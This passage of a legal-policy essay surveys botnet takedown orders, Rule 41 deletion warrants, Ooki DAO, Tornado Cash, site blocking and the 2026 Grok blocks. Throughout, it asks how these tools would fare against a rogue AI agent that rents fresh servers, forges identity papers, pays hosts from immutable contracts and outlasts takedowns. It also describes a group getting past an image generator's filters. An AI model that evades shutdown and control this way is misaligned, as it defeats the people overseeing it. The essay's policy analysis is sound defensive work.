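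Operators who hear about the lawsuit can move the botnet and destroy evidence, as ICANN's slides *DNS Abuse* point out, so the plaintiff starts by filing under seal and asking for an ex parte TRO. Judge Rossie Alston granted one in 2021 against people who had registered web addresses that looked like Microsoft's, for example with a lower-case L in place of a capital I. JURIST's *Microsoft obtains federal court order to disable malicious homoglyph domains* (2021) quotes his finding that "good cause and the interest of justice" justified acting without prior notice.

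In a more recent case, Microsoft filed a sealed complaint in Miami on 10 June 2026 against five unidentified defendants, over two malicious programs that relied on the same servers. It obtained a TRO the next day. The defendants received formal notice only on 24 June, two weeks after the filing, when Microsoft published *Amadey-StealC* (2026), a web page that gave "Does 1 to 5" 21 days to answer. The judge issued a preliminary injunction on 7 July.

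That web page also counted as service of the summons. A method of service must be reasonably likely to inform the defendant, but the plaintiff does not have to prove that anyone read the papers. In *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2*, a case about the Necurs botnet, which had infected over nine million computers, the court held that emails and a notice website satisfied both Rule 4 and the constitutional right to due process.

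Anonymity makes parts of the plaintiff's case easier. In 2025 Google sued 25 unidentified defendants over BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices. In its *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York treated Google's harm as irreparable partly because the defendants would probably ignore a judgment for damages. The judge also found no legitimate reason to let them continue. In Posner's formula, Hd, the harm to a wrongly restrained defendant, was close to zero.

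An AI agent might be harder to stop with a court order. If it also did legitimate work for paying customers, those customers could ask the judge to lift the order, much as WeChat's users asked a court to block the government's attempted ban on that app.

### Orders to the companies in between

A judgment against an unknown person doesn't take a server offline, so the plaintiff needs help from the companies that keep the operation connected. One way to get it is an in rem claim, which is a suit against the domain name itself. The Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act of 1999 lets a trademark owner bring one if the person behind the name can't be found or is outside the court's jurisdiction. The owner sues where the registrar is located, or where the registry (the company that keeps the master list for an ending such as .com) is located. The judge can cancel the name or transfer it to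 the trademark owner, but can't award damages.

This works well against a fake banking site but would rarely help against an AI agent, which doesn't need to use anyone's trademark and whose servers may have only numerical addresses.

Microsoft usually sues the operators themselves and uses the registry's location to argue that the court has power over them. In the AI case, Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) pointed out that the defendants used one .org and one .net address. The registries for both are in Reston, Virginia, so every visit depended on equipment run from there. The defendants had also copied images to an Amazon server in Virginia. As a fallback, Microsoft relied on the rule for foreign defendants who have ties to the United States as a whole but not to any one state. An agent that rented American servers would create the same kinds of ties, at least for a human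 operator who had set it up to do so.

The All Writs Act of 1789 gives judges a more direct way to involve other companies than Rule 65, which binds a supplier only if it is in active concert with the defendant, as CloudFlare was in *Arista*. The Act lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of" their jurisdiction. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court used it to uphold an order making a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialled. The company had done nothing wrong, but it was closely connected to the matter, its refusal could have frustrated the investigation, and helping was not a heavy burden.

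Google invoked both the Act and Rule 65 against BadBox. The judge authorised it to send the injunction to companies hosting the botnet's domains, with a list of steps to take. They were to:

- block the botnet's traffic and disable its servers;
- suspend all services to the operators and refuse to rent them replacements;
- say nothing to the operators until they had finished;
- keep any records that could identify the operators and give them to Google.

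The injunction's wording is weaker than the list suggests. It prohibits the defendants from certain acts, but lets Google serve it on the hosts "requesting" their "best efforts". A host that refused could argue that it hadn't disobeyed an order. It would still face some legal risk, because a company that knowingly keeps serving an enjoined operator is in a position closer to CloudFlare's.

Most of these steps would work against an AI agent on rented servers. The ban on new rentals would be the hardest to carry out, because a cloud company would have to recognise the same customer under a different name. In another case from 2026, the defendants used shell companies and forged identity papers to open more than 580 fraudulent Microsoft accounts, which they used to obtain certificates that make malicious software look trustworthy. Microsoft revoked over 200 certificates in October 2025, but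 the scheme continued until the company went to court, according to internetcases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation*. An AI agent that can forge convincing documents could get past the same identity checks.

### Waledac and Trickbot

Microsoft's first big case of this kind concerned Waledac, a botnet that could send over 1.5 billion spam messages a day. Tim Cranton, a Microsoft lawyer, announced that a federal judge in Virginia had granted a temporary restraining order against 27 John Does on 22 February 2010, cutting off 277 domains. Investigators suspected that the domains were hosted in China, according to CRN's *Microsoft Takes Down 277 Waledac Botnet Domains*, and a Chinese host could have ignored the order. It went instead to VeriSign, the American registry for .com and .net, which had to comply.

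The operation cut between 70,000 and 90,000 computers off from the botnet. Waledac's computers could also pass instructions to one another, so Microsoft used technical measures against those links in addition to the court order. Six months later the botnet remained inactive, but eWeek's *Microsoft Scores Court Victory Against Waledac Botnet* reported that 58,000 internet addresses still showed signs of infection. The operation had disconnected the malicious software without removing it. On 27 October Microsoft won the case by default and took ownership of the domains.

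Trickbot was harder to stop. It had infected over a million devices since 2016, and criminals used it to steal bank passwords and spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Microsoft wanted to disrupt it before the American election of 3 November 2020. It sued on 6 October and won a court order that day, according to Krebs on Security (2020). Six days later it announced the operation in *New action to combat ransomware ahead of U.S. elections* (2020). The order let Microsoft and its partners disable the internet addresses of Trickbot's servers, make the servers' contents inaccessible, suspend services to the operators and stop them from buying or leasing more servers.

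Microsoft also made a new legal argument, that Trickbot infringed the copyright in Microsoft's code. It chose copyright because many countries have copyright laws, while far fewer have good laws against computer crime. A plaintiff who wanted to stop a rogue AI agent in several countries would also need a claim that many countries recognise. A developer whose model had been stolen might have one in copyright or trade-secret law, but a member of the public who merely feared the agent would not.

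According to Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020), the company first identified 69 Trickbot servers and disabled 62 of them. The other seven were household and office devices, such as routers, that Trickbot had infected. The operators immediately tried to add 59 new servers, and Microsoft went back to court for further orders and disabled 58. By 18 October it had taken down 120 of the 128 servers, or 94%. Microsoft could find a new server and have it disabled in under three hours, and one hosting company acted within six minutes of being told.

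Other observers thought the botnet had survived. SecurityWeek's *TrickBot Botnet Survives Takedown Attempt* reported that it seemed to have resumed normal operations within days of the announcement. Paul Vixie, an internet security expert quoted by Fortune (2020), had predicted that it would survive because too many servers were "behind uncooperative national borders". Intel 471's *That was quick* attributed the recovery to the gang's backups, automated deployment and dedicated staff. A year later, researchers at the security company Check Point had counted more than 140,000 new victims since the takedown, according to The Cyber Post (2021).

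The two accounts are compatible. Microsoft counted the servers it knew about, while the others looked at the botnet's activity, and a botnet can work with a handful of servers if its infected computers have another way to find them. Microsoft had warned against judging the operation by its numbers at any single moment. The company aimed to keep the gang busy until the election, and it reported that the operators were spending their time on new servers instead of new attacks. Temporary disruption was a reasonable goal for an election but would be a poor one for an AI system that was dangerous all year round.

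If an agent rebuilt itself by renting new servers, the number online at any time would be roughly the number it rented each hour multiplied by the hours each one lasted. If it rented ten an hour and each lasted three hours, about 30 would be running, however many the authorities had already shut down. If every host acted within six minutes, only about one would be running. How quickly the hosts acted and how much money the agent had would therefore matter more than how quickly a judge ruled.

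In several cases, a judge has appointed a court monitor, an outsider who can approve further seizures under the original order, so that each new server does not require a new hearing. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes a monitor who oversaw a case against Russian state hackers from 2016 until March 2025. In the Necurs case, Microsoft worked out the formula the botnet used to choose future domain names and blocked six million of them in advance. An AI agent that chose its servers by reasoning about price and risk would be much harder to predict, so a monitor would be more useful against it than a list of addresses blocked in advance.

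### Storm-2139: stolen access to OpenAI's models

Microsoft's suit of December 2024 came closest to an order against unknown people misusing an AI model. Microsoft called the group Storm-2139. Its members collected API keys that customers had carelessly exposed. These keys let a customer's software use a hosted model, and the group used them to reach OpenAI's image generator on Microsoft's servers. It evaded the generator's filters with its own tools and sold access to others. Buyers made thousands of forbidden images, including fake sexual pictures of celebrities.

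Microsoft noticed the activity in July and August 2024 but did not sue until 19 December. By 10 January 2025 a judge in Virginia had authorised Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on, according to the case record in Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The investigation therefore took about four months or more, while the court took at most 22 days to authorise the seizure.

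The seizure also helped to identify the defendants. Microsoft redirected the site's traffic to its own computers, where investigators could study it. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), when the judge unsealed the case in January, members speculated online about who the John Does were, and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Others published the lawyers' personal details. On 27 February the company named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified someone in Illinois but dropped those claims for the time being to avoid interfering with a possible criminal case.

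The four defendants did not come to Virginia after being named. An American judge is unlikely to be able to jail someone in Iran for contempt, though a defendant in Britain faces a greater risk. Microsoft said the seizure had disrupted the group but gave no figure for how much of the group's network went offline.

| Case | Speed | What went offline | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waledac, 2010 | Seizure under a secret TRO; ownership of the domains 8 months later | 277 domains | Silent for at least 6 months |
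| Trickbot, 2020 | Order on the day of filing | 94% of known servers within 12 days of the order | Active again within days |
| Storm-2139, 2024–25 | Seizure authorised within 22 days of filing | One important website; overall share unknown | Four defendants named 70 days after filing |

Microsoft also had the advantage of running the model on its own machines, so it could cancel stolen keys and improve its filters without anyone's permission. A plaintiff might lack that advantage against an independent agent. Cancelling keys would not have stopped Storm-2139 if it had been running a copy of an open-weight model on rented servers abroad.

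These suits work partly through fear, as the group's quarrels after the unsealing show. People who think they may be identified make mistakes, inform on each other or give up. An AI agent might do none of these things, although its human helpers would.

### Warrants to delete malicious software

Waledac's infected computers stayed infected because a civil order against a domain doesn't remove the malware from them. The FBI can reach the computers themselves with a warrant under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. A magistrate judge's search warrants normally cover only property in the judge's own district. A 2016 amendment to the rule lets one judge authorise remote searches in many districts if hackers have damaged computers in at least five, in breach of section 1030(a)(5) of the main federal hacking law.

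The FBI used this power against PlugX, malicious software that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used to steal files. It spread through USB drives, and most owners had no idea they had it. Each infected computer contacted a server at one fixed internet address. French police had gained access to that server, and PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. The plan, set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, had four steps:

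1. An infected computer contacts the server, as PlugX has programmed it to do.
2. The FBI and the French police use PlugX to ask for the computer's internet address.
3. If the address is in the United States, they send the command to self-delete.
4. PlugX removes its files, along with the settings that restart it.

The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files. A judge issued the first warrant on 28 August 2024. Each warrant lasted 14 days, and the FBI kept renewing them because computers contacted the server at different times. The ninth and last expired on 3 January 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that the operation had by then cleaned about 4,258 American computers and networks. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but the two figures can't be used to calculate a success rate, because one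 computer can use several addresses over time.

Nobody told the owners beforehand. The FBI asked to delay notice until 11 January, arguing that publicity would let the hackers alter PlugX while some computers were still infected. Afterwards it asked internet providers to inform their customers. The practice is uncomfortable, since government agents ran commands on thousands of innocent people's computers, but in this case the intrusion was small. The warrants did not let the FBI read or copy the contents of files, and the command removed only PlugX, which the owners would have wanted gone.

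The warrants covered only computers in the United States, although the French server could have sent the same command anywhere. Rule 41 gives American judges power across American districts, but deleting files on a computer in Germany is policing on German territory and needs Germany's consent or German legal process. An unfriendly government might treat a clean-up it had not agreed to as an attack. The FBI therefore checked first that each address was in the United States, and every other country had to decide what to do about its own machines.

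Such a warrant might also be used against an AI agent that had broken into thousands of computers, but the agent could be harder to remove than PlugX, which was unusually easy because it had one fixed server and a tested command for deleting itself. An agent whose copies worked independently might have neither, so the FBI would have to write its own removal tool and show the judge that it was safe. This part of the rule would not cover servers that an agent paid for, because nobody had damaged them. Rule 41 has a separate provision for computers whose location someone has concealed by technical means, but if a known American cloud company ran the servers, it would be simpler to serve an ordinary warrant on the company.

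The hacking law punishes "whoever" does the damage, and an AI system is not a person. If the system broke in against its maker's wishes, perhaps nobody committed the crime that the FBI must be investigating to get a warrant. The FBI could probably still get a first warrant, because it would need only probable cause to suspect a human hacker. The problem would become serious if the evidence then showed that no human hacker was involved.

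### Ooki DAO: a lawsuit delivered by chat box

A John Doe lawsuit also assumes that there is an unidentified person to sue. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued Ooki DAO, which was less like a person. It was a decentralised autonomous organisation, a group that runs software on a blockchain (a shared record kept on many computers) and makes decisions by a vote of the people who hold its digital tokens. Ooki's software let people make leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices, and the CFTC said that this required a registration that Ooki didn't have. The founders of the company that first ran the software had already settled with the regulator.

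Ooki DAO had no address and no publicly identifiable member who could accept the papers, according to the law firm Proskauer. The CFTC therefore submitted them through the help chat box on Ooki's website and posted a notice in its online forum. The CFTC told the judge that Ooki had created the difficulty by organising this way. As evidence that Ooki had received notice, it cited discussion of the lawsuit in Ooki's Telegram group and 112 views of the forum post, according to CoinDesk's *The CFTC Served Ooki DAO Papers by Posting Them* (2022).

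Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the method in his *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Alternative Service*. Four outside groups then objected. One of them, the DeFi Education Fund, argued that neither a chat box nor a forum was likely to reach the token holders whose votes made them members. The objection was serious because a member of an unincorporated group can be personally liable for what the group does, and the 112 views could all have come from journalists. Orrick nevertheless confirmed his decision on 20 December 2022, as Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC’s Service of Process Through Online Forum, Chat Box* (2022) reported. He held that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association that could be sued under its own name.

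Nobody appeared to defend Ooki DAO. On 8 June 2023, eight and a half months after the CFTC sued, Judge Orrick granted a default judgment, imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website removed. According to the law firm Hunton, he considered closing the website critical because the public reached the software through it. Removing a website keeps most customers away, but the programs stay on the blockchain, where a skilled user can often still run them.

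The CFTC's method of service would be easy to use on an AI agent, which might well have an inbox or a chat window and would read what arrived there. The rest of the reasoning is harder to apply, because California law defines an unincorporated association as two or more persons who join by mutual consent for a common purpose. Ooki's token holders were people who voted, but a single agent with no human members has nobody to form an association, so there would be no defendant for a default judgment to bind.

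A plaintiff would do better to look for people connected to the agent. If investors held tokens that gave them votes over its budget or a share of its earnings, *Ooki* suggests that a court could treat them as an association and hold it responsible. If there are no such people, the only remaining targets are the companies that rent servers to the agent. A judge could order those companies to act, but the plaintiff would first need a human defendant, even an unidentified one, to open the case.

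### Tornado Cash and programs that nobody can change

Some software does not depend on a hosting company that a judge could give orders to. In 2021 Google sued two men over a botnet whose infected computers could look up new server addresses in Bitcoin transactions, which no registry can delete. Judge Denise Cote granted a TRO on 7 December, and the case became one of the few in which the defendants appeared. They persuaded her to set aside a default, arguing among other things that Google had never served them, but she eventually entered judgment against them, according to SDNY Blog.

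Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that pools many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily tell who paid whom. It runs through smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain. The US Treasury sanctioned it under IEEPA in 2022, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued, and on 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. Levin, McDonald and colleagues summarise the decision in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions*.

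The case turned on what counts as "property" under IEEPA. The judges distinguished two kinds of smart contract, as the Yale Journal on Regulation explains. Someone controls a changeable contract and can alter it. An immutable contract "cannot be altered or removed from the blockchain", even by its authors, and the case concerned contracts of that kind. The court then reasoned in three steps:

1. Property is something that a person can own.
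2. Owning a thing includes being able to keep others from using it.
3. Nobody could keep anyone from using these contracts, so nobody could own them, and IEEPA did not let the Treasury block them.

The Treasury argued that its own regulations defined property broadly enough to include contracts and services. The court rejected that too. According to BakerHostetler (2024), the court reasoned that a smart contract of this kind is not an agreement, because there is no other party, or a service, because no one performs it. The judges recognised that criminals would go on using the software but said that updating a 1977 statute was a job for Congress.

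The sanctions could punish Americans who used the contracts, but they could not switch the contracts off, and North Korean hackers had no reason to care about American penalties. The ruling therefore took away a power that had mostly restrained people who were willing to obey it. Deterring honest customers was still useful, because a mixer hides stolen money better when many of them use it. In March 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash.

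Today's AI agents are much easier to treat as property than an immutable contract. Running a large model inside a blockchain program would be prohibitively expensive, so an agent needs ordinary chips in somebody's building. The building's owner can turn them off, which makes the servers and the agent's cloud account property under the *Van Loon* test. If a foreigner had an interest in them, the president could block them under IEEPA, subject to its exemptions. Published weights fall between agents and immutable contracts. Nobody can recall every copy, but whoever holds a copy can delete it, so each copy has an owner even if the model as a whole does not.

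An agent could still keep its money in an immutable contract programmed to pay any company that hosted a copy of the agent. A court in the Fifth Circuit would have to hold that the government could not block the contract under IEEPA, and no court order could delete it. Officials could forbid hosting companies in their jurisdiction to accept the money or run the agent, but companies elsewhere could still collect payment for hosting it.

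## Blocking offshore services through internet providers and other intermediaries

A service whose host ignores foreign courts still needs other companies to reach customers. People in Britain or Indonesia get to a website through a local internet provider, find it with a search engine and install its app from a store. Most of those companies have staff and money in the user's country. An intermediary order requires one of them to cut the service off, and it works without the operator's help.

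How much an order achieves depends on which company receives it. A search engine can remove its links to a site, but people who know the address can still go there. An app store can stop new installations and updates, but existing copies keep working. When DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores in January 2025, registered users went to the website instead. A host can switch a service off worldwide, but an offshore operator will usually choose an offshore host. A registry can redirect a domain name, as in the botnet cases, if the court has power over that registry. Almost every user in a country needs an internet provider, so most of the law on blocking concerns these companies.

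### Three ways to block a site

To open a website, a computer first looks up the numerical address for the site's name through a DNS resolver, a kind of directory normally run by the user's internet provider. The computer then sends its request to that address. A provider can interfere at either step, or it can inspect the traffic itself.

| Method | What the provider does | How people get round it | What else it may block |
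|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name (DNS) blocking | Its resolver withholds the address | Users switch to another resolver or a VPN; the operator registers a new name | Everything else under the same name |
| Address (IP) blocking | It drops traffic to the numerical address | Users switch to a VPN; the operator moves to a new address | Every other site at that address |
| Traffic filtering | It inspects connections for a forbidden site or page | Users encrypt more of the connection, usually with a VPN | Little if well aimed, but it costs more and intrudes on everyone's privacy |

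A VPN defeats all three methods, because the provider sees only a connection to the VPN company. Ordinary web encryption also limits filtering, because a provider can usually tell which site a customer is visiting but not which page. It therefore cannot block one feature of a large site without blocking the whole site.

AI services are hard to block by address. EFF points out that many websites now run on cloud systems or share addresses with unrelated sites, so blocking a chatbot's address may also block a hospital's booking page. Some companies also resell access to dozens of models through a single service, and many apps send their users' questions to a model from their own servers. If those servers are abroad, a customer in the blocking country never connects directly to the forbidden service, so the local internet provider has no connection to that service to block.

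### Britain: from Newzbin2 to football

In 2010, the High Court in London ruled against the operator of Newzbin, a website that indexed pirated films, and the company went into administration. A new site, Newzbin2, soon appeared at the same web address. It was run through a company in the Seychelles and used servers in Sweden. The film studios then sued BT, Britain's largest internet provider, although BT had done nothing wrong.

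They relied on section 97A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which allows an injunction against a service provider that knows someone is using its service to infringe copyright. Mr Justice Arnold agreed in July 2011 that the section applied, and in October he gave BT 14 days to block Newzbin2. BT already had a suitable system, called Cleanfeed, for blocking images of child abuse. It diverted traffic for suspect addresses to a filter, which checked the page requested so innocent pages at the same address could get through. Before the block began, the site's operators released software to evade it. Arnold thought the order would be justified even if it stopped only a minority of users.

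Section 97A does not cover trade marks, so when the owners of Cartier and other luxury brands wanted providers to block sites selling counterfeits, they had to seek an order under the court's general power to grant injunctions, as 5RB's *Supreme Court win for ISPs in web-blocking costs case* explains. Arnold granted the order in 2014, and the Court of Appeal upheld it in 2016. In the final appeal, the UK Supreme Court's *Cartier International AG and others v British Telecommunications Plc and another* (2018), the providers disputed only who should pay for carrying it out.

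The Court of Appeal had made the providers pay for the block, with Lord Justice Briggs dissenting (Flett and Patten, 2018). The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the providers. Lord Sumption reasoned that a provider was "merely providing a network which has been abused by others" (quoted in the legal newsletter IRIS Merlin). The rights owner therefore has to reimburse the provider for the cost of the block.

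*Cartier* did not depend on a special blocking statute, so if an offshore AI service violated someone's legal rights, that person could ask an English judge for a similar order. The claimant would need a recognised right, not just a general fear of the service, and would have to pay for the block.

Blocking pirated broadcasts of live sport required a faster kind of order, because a block is useless once the match is over. In March 2017 the Premier League, which runs England's top football competition, obtained an order to block the servers that sent out pirated video, instead of the websites that linked to them. The league's contractors could add new servers during a match without returning to the judge. Arnold limited the order to about two months and to times when matches were being played. He also required the list of servers to start afresh each week and the league to notify the hosting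 companies.

Most of the providers supported the application, and several sold the matches to their own customers. If a court were asked for a similar order against an AI service, the providers might have no such commercial interest in helping.

### Italy's 30-minute deadline

Italy lets copyright holders get pirate streams blocked without going to a judge. Under a law of July 2023, they enter the streams' domain names and IP addresses into a platform called Piracy Shield, and internet providers have to block them within 30 minutes. The communications regulator, AGCOM, started running the system in February 2024.

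Within weeks, somebody had entered a Cloudflare address shared by many unrelated websites, and many Italians could not reach any of them. On 19 October 2024 the system blocked a domain that Google Drive uses to deliver files. A copyright holder had submitted the wrong name and nobody had stopped it in time, so students and businesses lost access to their documents for hours.

AGCOM also wanted Cloudflare to block pirate sites on its public DNS resolver. Cloudflare refused, arguing in part that one country's regulator should not decide which sites a resolver used worldwide will block. In January 2026, AGCOM fined the company about €14 million.

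Piracy Shield is fast because nobody has to weigh evidence before a block starts. Skipping that step is a tolerable risk if the worst mistake is a few hours without a website, but it wasn't tolerable for people who needed their files. A government that wanted such a system for dangerous AI could reduce mistakes with little effort by keeping a list of shared addresses and essential services that nobody may block without a human check. It would also need someone on duty to reverse errors immediately.

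### Does blocking change what people do?

The best evidence comes from Britain, where judges ordered internet providers to block one large piracy site in 2012, 19 in 2013 and 53 in 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) uses data from a company that pays people to let it record their browsing. For the 2014 blocks, the data cover 24,620 people from August 2014 to February 2015.

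The six providers under order served 98% of the market, leaving no unaffected control group, so the economists compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users and non-users. If the blocks changed behaviour, the heavy users should have changed most. For 2012 and 2013, the company would release only averages for ten groups of users, which makes those results less precise.

| Sites blocked | Visits to the blocked sites | Other piracy sites | Visits to VPN sites | Paid streaming |
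|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (The Pirate Bay), May 2012 | Down 80–95% | Up at other torrent sites | Up | No lasting change |
| 19, November 2013 | Down 80–90% | Down at file-hosting sites; no sign of a fall at torrent sites | Up | Up about 8% among affected users |
| 53, November 2014 | Down 88% | Down | No significant change | Up 7–12% among affected users |

Danaher and his co-authors think the number of blocked sites mattered because finding a new one takes effort. Someone who loses one site probably knows another, but someone who loses 19 has to search for an unfamiliar site, learn to use it and risk downloading malicious software. That makes a Netflix subscription more attractive. The researchers also considered whether a large wave of blocks frightened people, but doubted it because fear should have reduced visits to torrent sites as well as file-hosting sites in 2013.

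The increase in paid viewing was small in absolute terms, at about 0.16 to 0.25 extra visits to paid services a month per affected user after the 2014 blocks. The study followed people for only three months after each wave, so it cannot show whether they eventually found new piracy sites. On a stricter statistical test, the 2013 increase was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. Netflix had opened in Britain only in January 2012, so users may have had fewer good legal alternatives when The Pirate Bay was blocked. The research centre behind the study receives money from the American film industry, though the economists say nobody outside the team had any control over the work.

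The 2012 result also does not quite show that blocking a single site was pointless. The heaviest users of The Pirate Bay cut their visits from about 231 a month to 12, while their visits to other torrent sites rose from about 80 to 103. That increase offset only about a tenth of the drop. Some people may have reached The Pirate Bay through mirror sites (copies at new addresses), which the study may not have counted as the same site. Others may have downloaded more on each visit.

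VPNs seem to have undermined blocking less than its opponents expect. The tracking software ran on people's own computers, so it could record visits to blocked sites even through a VPN, and those visits still fell by 88% in 2014. In a French study, however, about 98% of people who used an alternative resolver and then met a block looked for another route, according to *Written Testimony of Christopher A. Mohr* (2026). Those people had already changed their settings once, so they were probably more determined than the average customer.

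How well blocking would work against AI depends on the danger. If one chatbot sends its users' data to a hostile state, blocking it would keep most people away, and it would not matter if they moved to a safer competitor. If the danger is an ability that many models share, such as writing malicious code, blocking one service would mostly send its users to the others. The authorities would have to block most of them at once, and determined users could still get round the blocks, as they could during Italy's ChatGPT ban.

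### Can one country's court order a block everywhere?

A national block leaves the service available in other countries, so judges have sometimes tried to use a global intermediary to stop an operator everywhere. The leading case is *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc.*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided on 28 June 2017.

Equustek, a small company in British Columbia, made devices that let industrial machines communicate. It accused a former distributor, Datalink, of using stolen trade secrets to copy them. Datalink ignored court orders, left the province and kept selling from an unknown location abroad. Google voluntarily removed 345 of Datalink's pages from its Canadian search results, but Datalink moved its products to new pages, and buyers outside Canada could still find them. In 2014 a judge ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide.

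Google appealed and lost by seven votes to two. Justice Abella wrote, "The Internet has no borders — its natural habitat is global." Most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada, so an order limited to Canada would not have prevented the harm. She thought the burden on Google was slight, and said Google could ask a Canadian court to change the order if obeying it would break another country's law. The two dissenters objected that Google was not a party to the original dispute, that the supposedly temporary order was in effect permanent, and that nobody had shown it would work, since buyers could find Datalink in other ways.

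Google next went to a federal court in California. On 2 November 2017 Judge Edward Davila temporarily barred Equustek from enforcing the order in the United States, and in December he made the ban permanent. Equustek did not appear. Davila relied on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from liability for information that others provide, and wrote that the Canadian order "threatens free speech on the global internet". But in April 2018 a judge in British Columbia refused to lift the original order. He pointed out that Google could obey it without breaking American law, which did not require Google to list Datalink's websites.

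Both rulings could stand because Google had offices and money in Canada, where the order remained enforceable despite the American ruling. A court could use the same leverage to make a global app store or search engine drop a foreign AI service. The risk is that courts in every other country can do the same. A judge in a country that censors its press could cite *Equustek* as precedent for ordering the worldwide removal of a chatbot that criticises the government.

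### American law and the bills of 2026

The United States has no working system for blocking foreign websites. Section 512(j) of its copyright statute appears to let courts order an internet provider to block a particular foreign location. But Mohr, who heads a trade association for software and information companies, told a House subcommittee in June that nobody had used it successfully. He added that the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music* had made it harder to sue providers over their customers' piracy, and that this had increased copyright holders' interest in blocking.

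Congress shelved the Stop Online Piracy Act, a blocking bill, in 2012 after a huge public protest. Two new blocking bills appeared in September 2026. Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026) announced the DEFEND IP Act, which would let each provider choose how to carry out a block. Representative Darrell Issa had introduced the rival American Copyright Protection Act less than two weeks earlier.

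*Unified U.S. Site Blocking Bill Targets ISPs and DNS Resolvers*, by Van der Sar, describes a two-step process in both bills. A copyright holder first asks a federal judge to designate a foreign site as a piracy site. The DEFEND IP Act gives the site's operator 20 days to respond, though the judge can act without a response. The copyright holder can then request an order requiring internet providers with at least 50,000 subscribers and the largest public DNS resolvers to block the site. The judge must consider whether a block is "technically feasible and effective" and whether a less burdensome measure would work. An order lasts a year, and the judge can renew it or update it when the site moves.

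The bills differ most over VPNs. The DEFEND IP Act exempts companies that offer only VPN services. Van der Sar reports in *U.S. Site Blocking Bill Adds VPNs to the List of Blocking Intermediaries* that Issa's bill would cover VPN companies with more than 100,000 American users. That would close the easiest way round a block, but it would also interfere with a tool that companies and journalists use for security. Writing for EFF, Mullin (2026) argues in *Congress Has Another Site-Blocking Bill, And This One Targets VPNs* that site blocking undermines basic internet infrastructure. Issa's bill would at least compensate wrongly blocked sites with up to $250,000, while the DEFEND IP Act offers them no money.

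Both bills would revive the dispute in *Equustek*, because a public resolver cannot easily limit a block to one country. Mohr said some resolver companies had left European markets rather than comply with blocking orders. Each bill will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first.

Even if a site-blocking bill passed, it would do little about dangerous AI. The DEFEND IP Act covers sites that are designed or marketed for piracy or have no other significant commercial purpose, which excludes general chatbots. IEEPA would be a better basis for blocking a foreign AI service, since the 2020 IEEPA order against WeChat covered companies carrying the app's traffic. The 2024 law against TikTok does not require internet providers to block anything.

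### Indonesia, Malaysia and Grok

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, in January 2026 after people used it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January and Malaysia the next day, making them the first countries to do so, according to Michigan Public's *Malaysia, Indonesia become first to block Musk's Grok over AI deepfakes* (2026). The Philippines blocked it from 16 to 21 January, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026).

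Neither of the first two governments went to court beforehand. Malaysia's communications regulator had sent notices to xAI and to X, Musk's social network, earlier that month. It considered their replies inadequate because the companies relied mainly on users to report abuse. It called the block a "preventive and proportionate measure" and said it would last until effective safeguards were in place. The Indonesian ministry acted on initial findings that Grok could not reliably stop people from making pornography out of photographs of Indonesians.

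The blocks were easy to evade. The Guardian reported on 13 January that people in both countries could still use Grok, and a post from Grok's own account on X had described Malaysia's measure as a lightweight DNS block that users could get round with a VPN or a change of settings. Grok was also built into X, which both governments left open. Because X encrypts its traffic, an internet provider could not have blocked Grok's replies there without blocking all of X, which would have cut off millions of people who had never made a fake image.

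Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, after 12 days. The regulator had met representatives of X two days earlier and said the company had confirmed that the required safeguards were working, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The regulator promised to keep monitoring but, as Channels TV noted, did not say what the safeguards were, so outsiders could not check whether X had met the conditions.

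Indonesia waited until 1 February, when the state news agency ANTARA reported that the ministry was restoring access conditionally. X had written to the minister listing stronger technical protection, limits on some features, stricter internal rules and an incident-response procedure. Officials said they would keep testing these measures and block Grok again if the measures failed, according to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*.

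It is hard to tell how much the blocks contributed to the changes. X had restricted image generation to paying users before Indonesia acted. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, but Britain's media regulator and California's attorney general had opened investigations that same week. The blocks did get X's representatives to a meeting and produce a written commitment. They probably worked better at putting pressure on X, which wanted its users back, than at keeping those users off Grok. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, saw the blocks as evidence that Southeast Asian governments were becoming early movers on AI safety.

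An operator like Clothoff's, by contrast, has no reputation to protect and no other business in the country, so a block would work only if it kept users from reaching the service.

### Weights that people have already copied

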